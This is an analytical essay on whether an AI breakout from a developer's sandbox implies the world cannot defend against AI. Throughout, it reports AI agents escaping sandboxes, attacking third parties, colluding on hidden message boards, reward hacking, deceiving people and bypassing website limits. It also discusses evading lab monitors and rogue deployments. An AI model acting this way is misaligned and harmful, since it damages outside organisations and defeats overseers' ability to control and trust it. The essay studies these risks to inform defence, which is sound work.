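# Does failing to contain an AI in the lab imply failing against AI in the wild?

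## What counts as the lab, the wild and failure

Many people hold that if an AI developer cannot contain its own system in a test environment, the rest of the world could not defend itself against such a system outside. The argument spread after July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mayagentic's *Rogue Agents*, a sales page for software that polices AI, puts the argument briefly: "Containment failed in the lab. Don't bet production on it." ("Production" means the live systems a business depends on.) Booth (2026) argues more carefully in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained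 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a US Senate subcommittee met on 30 September to discuss how to secure the country against attacks by AI agents, and that witnesses went through the Hugging Face attack in detail.

The same event can also support nearly the opposite advice. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, concludes that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. That advice makes sense only if defence outside the lab can work even though containment inside it failed. Much therefore depends on what "the lab", "the wild" and "failure" mean, and people who argue about the July incident often use these terms differently.

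### Models, agents and sandboxes

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on machines they control and let customers send requests.

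A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step in a task and carries that step out, for example by running a command or opening a web page. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, explains why one agent often turns into many. When a loop runs for a long time, its instructions become cluttered and the model may lose track of the task. The main loop therefore delegates single steps to secondary loops, which start with uncluttered instructions and can delegate steps of their own. The “swarm” in headlines may therefore be one or two models running many times over, all from the same weights on the same company's machines.

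A sandbox is a computing environment that its operator has closed off from other systems, usually including the internet. Developers want to learn before anyone else how a new model could be misused, but their ordinary safeguards interfere with the measurement, since a model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test however skilled it is. For the July test, which measured whether models could find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI relaxed some of its usual cybersecurity safeguards and relied on isolation instead (Furze, 2026, *Rogue AI*). Schneier concludes that, with the filters gone, nothing in the models would stop them from trying to break out of the sandbox.

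Confinement also limits what researchers can learn from a test. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication in models released up to mid-2025. They found that none had high external validity, meaning they would not trust any of the results to carry over to real use. For the most dangerous properties, they suspect that no researcher could responsibly run a realistic enough test. They worry that artificial tests hide risk, though such tests could in principle also overstate it.

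Containment means keeping an AI's actions and weights inside an environment that its developer controls. "The lab" is any such environment, wherever the machines are. An AI is in the wild when it operates outside every environment controlled by a party trying to contain it. Many cases fall between the two, because an AI can act outside the lab while its weights remain there.

### Four events under the word "escape"

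Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) separates four kinds of event that people tend to merge when they talk about rogue AI. The table sets out a similar division and shows where things stood as of that October post.

| Event | Where the weights run | Reported by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in: an AI enters someone else's system without permission | Anywhere | Yes |
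| Breakout: an AI acts beyond the environment meant to confine it | The developer's machines | Yes |
| Full escape: a copy runs where the developer can neither control it nor switch it off | Someone else's hardware | No |
| Rogue deployment inside the developer: agents run there without the knowledge or permission of those responsible | The developer's machines | No |

Breaking in is the most familiar of these to defenders, since criminals have done it for decades with viruses and deceptive emails. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year but still calls the problem largely manageable, because much of defence is finding flaws as soon as attackers do and patching them.

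An AI can break out of a lab's sandbox without breaking into anyone else's systems. The July agents did both, escaping OpenAI's sandbox and then breaking into Hugging Face, which is perhaps why people treat the two as one event. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a case from 20 September in which only a breakout was reported. An OpenAI research model, working in a training sandbox without web access, found a network service that still responded and used it to put questions to a public chatbot. After a successful trial question, it sent 18 more. Fourteen concerned its assigned task, and four asked how to search the web, fetch websites or find another way out.

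In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, agents acted outside the intended scope without breaking out of their sandboxes. The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs with seven models. Some agents contacted real people with malicious files. Scientific American notes that this did not involve a breakout, because the institute had deliberately switched internet access on. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) nevertheless calls this case and another escapes in its headline. The British case is valuable evidence about how well an AI behaves when it has access to real people, but poor evidence about whether anyone can confine an AI, because the institute had not tried to block the agents' access to the internet.

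A full escape requires much more of an AI. Its weights have to leave the lab, and the copy has to find hardware to run on. Sourbut classed this as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". An open-weight model running on a stranger's computer wouldn't count as an escape, even though it fits the physical description, because its developer released it on purpose.

The term "rogue deployment" comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post by Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when their goals are bad. One kind is a full escape that nobody authorised. The other stays inside the developer's own datacentre, which makes it easy to overlook. Sourbut describes something similar, insider infiltration, which he also listed as hypothetical. The July agents came near it in one respect, since thousands of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board,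 according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But OpenAI had started the test runs itself, so the agents had permission to run. Their secret communication is serious, but less so than agents running without anyone's permission. Researchers have practised for that possibility too. Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a hostile model could start a rogue deployment there unnoticed.

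Where an AI ends up shows little about how hard it had to work to get there. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the 2026 headlines by cause. In one group, OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses in their containment. In another, which involved Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular, someone had set up the evaluation incorrectly. A third was a controlled study. "The lab failed to contain the AI" can therefore mean that the AI beat a strong barrier, or that the barrier was weak or missing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe a split over the summer's incidents. Security practitioners mostly see a lack of basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly see a crisis in getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two camps, but they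 agree with the practitioners that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If they are right, the events of July show that OpenAI did not contain its models, but inferring that containment would fail in the wild requires showing that OpenAI could not have contained them.

### Three kinds of external AI

External AI is any hostile or uncontrolled AI that a defender, such as a hospital or a ministry, faces from outside. It may be a system that escaped from its developer, a similar system that someone else built, or a system that people are using to do harm. The origin matters little to a defender under attack, but a containment failure has different implications for each kind.

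The first case is an escaped system. If the unreleased model's weights had escaped during the July test, as its actions did, the test would be direct evidence about the threat, because defenders would face the same weights with the same skills. There would also be some evidence in the defenders' favor. According to Booth, Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

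ROME is an example of a system built by someone else. Meyer's *When AI Goes Rogue* describes how this agent, while training at a research lab affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, began mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The engineers at first suspected a human intruder. The quality of OpenAI's sandbox made no difference to ROME. If one company's model can break out and attack a third party, other companies' models will probably be able to do so at some point, but we can't tell from OpenAI's failure when they will be able to or how well those companies will guard them.

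Misuse may not involve a containment failure at all. Furze mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Nobody had to let those agents out, since the software was freely available. A breakout is still relevant to misuse, because it shows skills that a criminal could direct. It is much weaker evidence about the AI's own inclinations, but those hardly matter for misuse, since the criminal supplies the intent. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert distinguishes capability from intent and says that an incident caused by inadequate containment does not show an AI choosing to escape. This offers some reassurance about scheming AI but none about ransomware gangs.

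Commentators confuse these cases without noticing. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* moves from the Hugging Face incident to doubts about "our ability to guard against the misuse of AI". Those doubts may well be justified, but they need a separate argument. OpenAI still holds the weights of its unreleased model after the July breakout, so criminals cannot run it themselves.

### Whose control

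Observers called the July incident the first real case of an AI "loss of control". Published definitions of that phrase differ on who has lost control.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. What happened in July plainly qualifies. A 2025 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among AI scientists from several countries, uses a much stricter definition, under which AI systems must "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and pose catastrophic risks. What happened in July does not meet that definition, because the models still ran on OpenAI's machines. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a very broad definition, which includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Read literally, it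 would cover each of the British institute's 19 out-of-scope actions.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who collected these definitions and many others, warn that such loose wording invites false alarms. They propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction. The Hugging Face attack looks like a deviation on this scale.

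Containment and control can also exist separately. A model in a sound sandbox may ignore every instruction, and a released model may act across the internet exactly as its user wishes. Verma (2026) adds in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind AI's capabilities, so a developer may be slow to learn that containment or control has failed.

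*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition that helps most with the lab and the wild. It defines control in general, not just control of AI, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control always belongs to somebody and applies at some level, so losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A company can lose control of an AI agent while the country around it still has food and electricity. People can also lose control of things they care about through disruption alone, even if no AI gains control of anything.

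Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply that losing control of an AI leads to losing control of the world people want, without making clear how one would cause the other. The inference from the lab to the wild has the same gap. In the lab, a developer fails when an AI acts or runs beyond the environment the developer set for it. In the wild, the defenders are hospitals, banks, power companies and governments, most of which have never operated a sandbox. They fail when they cannot keep the harm from external AI low enough to go on running what they depend on.

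## The argument, premise by premise

People who infer from a breakout that the world is defenceless rarely write out the steps in between. With the steps filled in, the argument has three premises:

1. The lab is the most favourable place to defend against an AI.
2. The AI that defenders meet outside is at least as capable as the one that got out.
3. Failing in the lab and failing outside are failures at the same task.

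Therefore whoever fails in the lab fails outside.

The defenders outside the lab are different people from the developer's staff, but that seems only to strengthen the argument, since hospital staff know much less about AI than OpenAI's staff do.

Logicians call this form of argument *a fortiori*, or "all the more so". Aristotle's example in the *Rhetoric* is that if even the gods do not know everything, human beings certainly don't. His principle is that a quality missing where it is more likely to exist is also missing where it is less likely. Here the quality is a successful defence, and the premise is that it is more likely in the lab than in the wild.

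The form persuades partly because ranking the two positions seems to be enough, so nobody has to know how a power grid works or how an AI would attack one. *Generation of Explanations for Logic Reasoning* (2023) points out that such arguments compare two cases along a dimension that often goes unstated, which leaves listeners to work it out for themselves. If someone can't lift a chair, most people will conclude that they can't lift a sofa either, because a sofa takes more strength. That conclusion is safe only if the task is lifting in both cases. A person too weak to lift a chair might still push a sofa across the room. In the argument about AI, premise 3 usually goes unstated.

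Premise 1 is plausible. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith prefers to watch AIs inside the lab for much the same reason, since there are fewer variables to control there than in the wider world. But labs want work out of their AIs. In *The Zookeeper*, jarbon observes that an AI locked forever in a computer with no outside connection would be perfectly contained but useless. Any AI worth having therefore gets some channel to the outside, so no developer contains its AI as tightly as it could.

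Premise 2 is doubtful on the day of a breakout and less doubtful some months later. According to Policy Gradients' *Control Failure*, labs have the most capable and least restricted versions of these systems before they ship as products. So unless the weights escape, defenders outside will usually face something weaker. Schneier thinks the labs' lead is only a few months. His evidence is that the Czech company Aisle reproduced the flaw-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos model with a smaller, cheaper model and better software around it, and that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rivals its American competitors. The Aisle result concerns a single skill, so it doesn't show that small models match large ones at everything an attacker needs. But it is enough to make premise 2 a matter of timing, and how much the timing matters depends on what defenders do with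 the lead time.

### A threshold model

Suppose that a single number, *a*, measures an AI's ability. The AI defeats the lab if *a* is at least *L*, and it defeats the world if *a* is at least *W*. Premise 2 then means that the AI outside has an ability of at least *a*. Premises 1 and 3 together mean that *W* is no higher than *L*, because the world is a weaker defender at the same task. If all three premises hold, they form a chain:

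ability of the AI outside ≥ *a* ≥ *L* ≥ *W*

The AI outside therefore defeats the world. But a breakout establishes only the middle step, that *a* has reached *L*. It gives no direct evidence about whether *W* is above or below *L*, and the conclusion follows only if *W* is no higher than *L*.

If *a* = 50, *L* = 40 and *W* = 70, the AI can break out of the lab, but the world withstands it even if it escapes completely. An observer who sees the breakout learns that *a* is at least 40 and may well feel that an AI could now defeat the world, though this one is 20 points short. A later AI with an ability of 75 would defeat both the lab and the world.

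Systems between the two thresholds matter in practice. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a similar category, the "nuisance rogue", which may resist shutdown and could do significant harm but lacks the capabilities or access to pose a serious containment challenge. Carlsmith places great hope in AIs that are below *W* but still very useful. In this "sweet spot", AIs cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures against them, but can radically improve how competently civilisation handles its problems. Some AIs in that range could probably get out of a poorly built sandbox.

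The model simplifies a good deal. Ability isn't really one number, and Carlsmith expects AI capabilities to be lopsided. Beating a sandbox mostly takes hacking skill, whereas doing lasting damage to a country might also take money, hardware and persuasion, and an AI that scores 50 at hacking could score 20 at the rest. *W* can also change. In an essay on when AIs would have reason to seek power, Carlsmith notes that the first superintelligent AI won't be released into today's world. Somewhat weaker AIs will already have been working, some of them on improving security, and their work could raise *W*. Finally, an AI that reaches *W* could defeat the world but might not try.

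### What counts as losing

The strongest reason to think that *W* may be above *L* is that failure has a lower threshold in the lab than in the world. A lab has failed as soon as one AI acts outside its sandbox, even if it only asks a chatbot questions. Outside the lab, a hospital can fail and recover, and the world as a whole fails, in the sense people fear, only when the harm becomes irreversible.

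The phrase "loss of control" makes it easy to shift from one of these standards to the other. Stix and colleagues, in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found that published definitions differ on whether people can regain control once they have lost it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both describe situations with no clear path to regaining control. Someone who uses the looser sense to describe July and the stricter one to predict what happens next has changed the task partway through the argument. The mildest degree in the playbook's scheme, deviation, covers harm below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. A lab could fail to contain an AI many times without the world going past deviation.

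The rules can outweigh the strength of the defenders' position, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an AI has a 0.5% chance of escaping a sandbox on each attempt. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Now suppose that causing irreversible harm outside takes 20 consecutive steps, such as finding hardware, getting money and evading detection. If each step has an 80% chance of success and one failure ends the campaign, the chance of completing all 20 is about 1%. The defenders' position is far stronger in the lab, since each step outside is 160 times as likely to succeed as an escape attempt. Yet they will almost certainly fail to contain the AI in the lab and almost certainly prevent irreversible harm outside.

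The large number of attempts is realistic. According to the investigation, around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the collaboration that led to the July attack, and about 700 of them joined the attack itself (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). A model can also escape well before it has any larger scheme. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing group Palisade Research, says in *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) that the model seems to have escaped "before it even had a plan" for its internet access.

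The AI's low chance of success in the example depends mostly on the assumption that one failure ends the campaign. If the AI could start over 100 times, its chance of completing all 20 steps at least once would rise from about 1% to about 69%. The difference in standards therefore protects the world only if defenders notice a failed campaign and shut it down, or learn enough from it to make the next one harder.

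Some prominent debates already treat the two failures separately. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to a review in Lawfare, the questions the book leaves open include how hard it is to give an AI the right aims and whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Ladish's conclusion from July, that "we don't know how to reliably control these models", is narrower than many commentators' and doesn't depend on premise 3.

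### If one escape is enough

But the world may not get to lose many battles with AI, because the first full escape cannot be undone. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes the general case with examples from engineering and war. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio on Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further corrections, and NASA lost it. France in 1940 could have recovered from losing any number of skirmishes with Germany, but once the German army was through the Ardennes, France could not refight the war using what it had learned. The essay argues that it is a fallacy of composition to conclude that a whole undertaking is forgiving because many of its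 parts are.

That is correct, so Hugging Face's survival of the July attack doesn't show that *W* is high. But it is also a fallacy to conclude that the whole is lost because one part is, and the inference from the lab to the wild depends on that step.

To bring *W* down to *L*, a breakout would have to lead to a full escape, and the full escape to irreversible harm. The July breakout did not lead to a full escape. Even an escape that nobody can undo would not necessarily cause irreversible harm. Nobody can recall Kimi K3 now that it has been released, and the world has carried on. An escaped AI might be far more dangerous than a released one, but the extra danger would come from its capabilities and goals, since neither AI can be recalled.

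The fatal update in the Viking case destroyed the means of correcting updates. This suggests that a single escape would lead to permanent defeat if the AI could disable whatever defenders would use against it, or could gain resources until it was able to. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system of this kind, one that is sophisticated, deeply entrenched and ready with countermeasures. Containment measures might only delay such a system. The reply is therefore sound for an AI whose ability is already near *W*, or that could reach *W* faster than defenders could respond, but a breakout alone does not show that an AI meets either condition.

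People dispute whether there is a single decisive threshold. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that the book's warnings make sense if there is a single point past which it is "game over", but finds that experience with AI so far does not suggest one. A commenter replies that even a gradual change can be decisive, because people can observe and learn from their failures before it, but afterwards "failure kills the observer". A comment under the *Irretrievability* essay quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of often conflating the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Christiano's distinction matters for breakouts because people have survived all of them so far and could study them. If *W* is a threshold that nobody can cross twice, the breakouts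 below it are among the few chances to find out where the defences are weak.

### What the cause of a breakout changes

The threshold model shows what the argument needs, but in practice nobody knows *L* or *W*. It is better to treat a breakout as evidence about whether the world is fragile or robust. A fragile world could not withstand the AI in question, and a robust one could. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

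Suppose that, before the breakout, the probability that the world is fragile is 0.3. Suppose also that in a fragile world the lab fails with probability 0.9, since whatever makes the AI hard to resist outside probably makes it hard to hold inside too. How much the failure shows then depends on how often the lab would fail in a *robust* world. For a careless lab that might be 0.6, because even a modest AI can get through a door that somebody left open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that the world is fragile after the careless lab fails:

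(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

If the lab was doing its best and would have failed in a robust world with probability only 0.1, the result is very different:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The table also includes an observer who cannot tell which kind of lab it was, and another who started out much less worried about the world.

| The lab that failed | Chance of failing in a robust world | Probability of a fragile world, starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.05 |
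|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Doing its best | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The same breakout can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on why it happened. Much of what emerged about July points towards carelessness. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, starting in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. Staff did not notice for weeks that models were colluding to cheat, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). The problem may be general. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think labs have repeatedly not deployed internal safeguards. A Harvard researcher in Meyer's article says that people there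 had long been calling for stronger sandboxes and had published a paper the year before on making escapes harder.

The often-cited fact that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for the test is a weaker reason to discount the result than it seems, because an attacker outside the lab can also use a model without safeguards. Schneier points out that a free and open model like Kimi K3 cannot have guardrails that bind its users. Switching off refusals therefore made the AI in the test more like those defenders might face. OpenAI's failure to notice what the agents were doing for weeks is evidence about its attention, but much weaker evidence about how hard the agents were to stop.

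If one of the richest AI companies neglects basic precautions, hospitals and water companies may well do the same, so a lab's carelessness is some evidence of a fragile world. Suppose that 80% of labs are careless in fragile worlds and 50% in robust ones. With the other numbers unchanged, a careless lab's failure raises the probability of a fragile world from 0.3 to 0.51, rather than to 0.39 as before. People who attribute the July failure to carelessness have a good reason to doubt that the AI was unstoppable, but not necessarily a reason to worry less about AI in the wild.

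### When containment succeeds

If OpenAI's sandbox had held in July, anyone reassured by that about AI in the wild would have needed a further argument. "Whoever fails in the lab fails outside" does not imply that whoever succeeds in the lab succeeds outside. Anyone who accepts premise 1 has a particular reason to doubt the second claim, since success in the easiest place is weak evidence of success in harder ones. In the threshold model, an AI with *a* = 30 stays inside a lab with *L* = 40 but would defeat a world with *W* = 20.

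An AI can cause harm without escaping. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that operators may grant an AI broad access because it is convenient, and that users can act on what they read in a text-only interface. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes a "slow capture" in which critical sectors come to depend on AI over several years while people lose the skills and institutions needed to oversee it. A perfect sandbox in a testing department would not prevent any of this. It would also have no effect on other developers' models or on open-weight ones.

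Successful containment may also mean only that the AI did not try to escape. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this to testing a future dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Good behaviour there proves little, because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. With the numbers for a lab doing its best, successful containment would cut the probability of a fragile world from 0.3 to about 0.05 if the AI was certain to try to escape, but only to 0.28 if there was a one in ten chance that it would try.

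Developers can reduce this problem by including a determined escape attempt in the test. Carlsmith recommends stress-testing, in which a "red team" of humans or AIs deliberately attacks the defences. He lists two requirements that are hard to meet together: the attackers must be about as capable as the AI that people are worried about, and the environment must resemble the real one while still being safe to attack. Even when a test meets both, he leaves open how much the red team's failure proves, since an equally capable AI might find a route the red team missed.

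## What a developer can do inside the lab

Premise 1 is that the lab is the most favourable place to defend against an AI. A developer does have powers over its own AI that a hospital or a bank will never have over an attacker. But the developer also has handicaps that they don't, most of which come from building AI.

### The developer's powers

A developer chooses what its AI can reach. A hospital has no such control over an attacker, though it can take itself off the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers of its unreleased models. By default, the only connection a hacking test may have outside the test is to the service that runs the model, and testers should check this before every evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls that should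 keep an AI off the internet even if it takes over one of the programs around it. A developer can also withdraw access it has already given. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after its Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites.

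The developer can also record nearly everything the AI does, often including its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. These records let the developer find out what happened long afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. Staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites research showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives.

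The developer can stop the AI partway through a task because the AI runs on machines the developer controls. Anthropic has built an automatic filter that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The developer can restart a run after a false alarm, losing only some time and computing power, so it can stop the AI on fairly weak suspicion.

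Retraining gives a developer some control over a model's inclinations, which a defender outside the lab has to take as given. In February, Anthropic saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to get high scores without doing its tasks, a habit called reward hacking. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 task environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Another AI simulated the sandbox and the targets, so the experiment is evidence about the model's inclinations rather than its skill at escaping.

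A developer can test the same AI repeatedly and replay a single moment with one detail changed. Anthropic did this with a run in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, it still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A bank that has been attacked can study what happened, but it can't rerun the attacker under different conditions.

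These powers depend heavily on holding the only copy of the weights. After the July breakout, OpenAI paused its most advanced models on its research machines wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. No copy of the weights existed outside the company, so the models could not keep running elsewhere. Shutting down a model can still be difficult. Large models run across data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when parts fail, and the developer may not control all of them, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

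Finally, a developer needs no one's permission to do any of this. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Earlier in the year it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Governments act more slowly. Stan reports that two members of the US House introduced a bill in July that would let the Homeland Security secretary order the shutdown of a dangerous system, and that in September Senator Rand Paul blocked a different bill that would have left control of shutdowns with the companies.

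### "We set the rules of the game"

These powers support a general argument for containment, which is that a developer who sets the rules can win against a more skilful opponent. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks will probably lose to a good club player. Similarly, an AI that is better than its developers at hacking might still lose if it has to run on their machines, under their monitoring, and they can stop it and start again.

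One reply is that software enforces the developers' rules, and software has flaws. OpenAI intended its July sandbox to be closed, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it.

Developers can also be wrong about the rules. In the incidents that Anthropic found, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, and neither company knew. Claude therefore mistook real companies for part of the exercise, at least at first. The false statement may have made things worse, since a model told that it was online might have behaved differently.

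A further problem is that AI companies mostly monitor their models with their own models. Wiblin asks why a company that doesn't trust a model not to sabotage it would trust the same model to report itself. His partial answer is that the company can plant examples of misconduct and check whether the monitor flags them. This is another advantage of setting the rules, though Wiblin says companies were not yet running such checks at scale in May.

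The most important reply for the future is that a handicap large enough for one model may be too small for the next. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but followed a conflicting instruction to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had found no hole and given up. By November, OpenAI's account of its safeguards treated the July incident as proof that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

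These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. Setting the rules raises *L*, the ability an AI needs to get out in the threshold model, but a capable enough AI could still reach it. How much *L* rises depends on how well the developer enforces the rules.

### Why a lab is hard to defend

Developers want useful work from an AI, and this undermines their control over what it can reach. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that the July agents got out through the only network connection OpenAI allowed them, a service for fetching software packages. Even so, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way for its models to run code, because so much of its research depends on it. Agents that help staff with everyday work often have more freedom than agents under test. Wiblin explains that they commonly inherit all the permissions of the employee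 who started them, since an agent that asks for approval at every step gets much less done.

Developers also run ability tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic accepts that this is safe only if the containment works, and says its usual safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. Hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. If a mistake in the set-up makes the task impossible, an agent will often look for another way to complete it, which may take it outside the permitted area.

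The models in a lab are also the newest ones, so a developer has to contain them while it is still finding out what they can do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* warns that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Before it continues any major training run, the company would like to have a structured safety argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for those industries, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

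An AI that wanted to run copies of itself would need computing power and its own weights, and the lab has both. Wiblin says an AI would attack an AI company because that is where the computing power is. Outside the lab, it would first have to find hardware. In May, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but Wiblin knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

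Staff do all this work in a hurry. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Safety measures also compete for resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which is a lot for a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals.

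One organisation's mistake can be enough to undo everything else. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched, six, or about one in 23,500, led to an attack on a real organisation. That failure rate is low by most standards, but containment fails at the first escape, which is why repeated attempts, each with a small chance of success, were so dangerous in the earlier example. All six failures stemmed from the misunderstanding with Irregular, so they were not independent.

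### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The best outside evidence on how these powers and handicaps balance is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but did not have the means to make it highly robust.

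METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains what "robust" means here. The agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down.

On means, METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. According to Wiblin, METR's tester at Anthropic collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were which.

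The agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did anything egregious to gain long-term power. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent whose only goal is to finish its task can still have a reason to take extra computing power.

The evidence on opportunity is mixed. Real monitoring systems have caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varies. The tester, acting in place of an AI, defeated Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could have read the tester's notes. An AI's chain of thought is roughly equivalent to those notes, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors in the same way. The tester expected that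 a hostile model could take individual actions undetected but would be caught within days, or at most weeks, because achieving anything substantial takes many actions.

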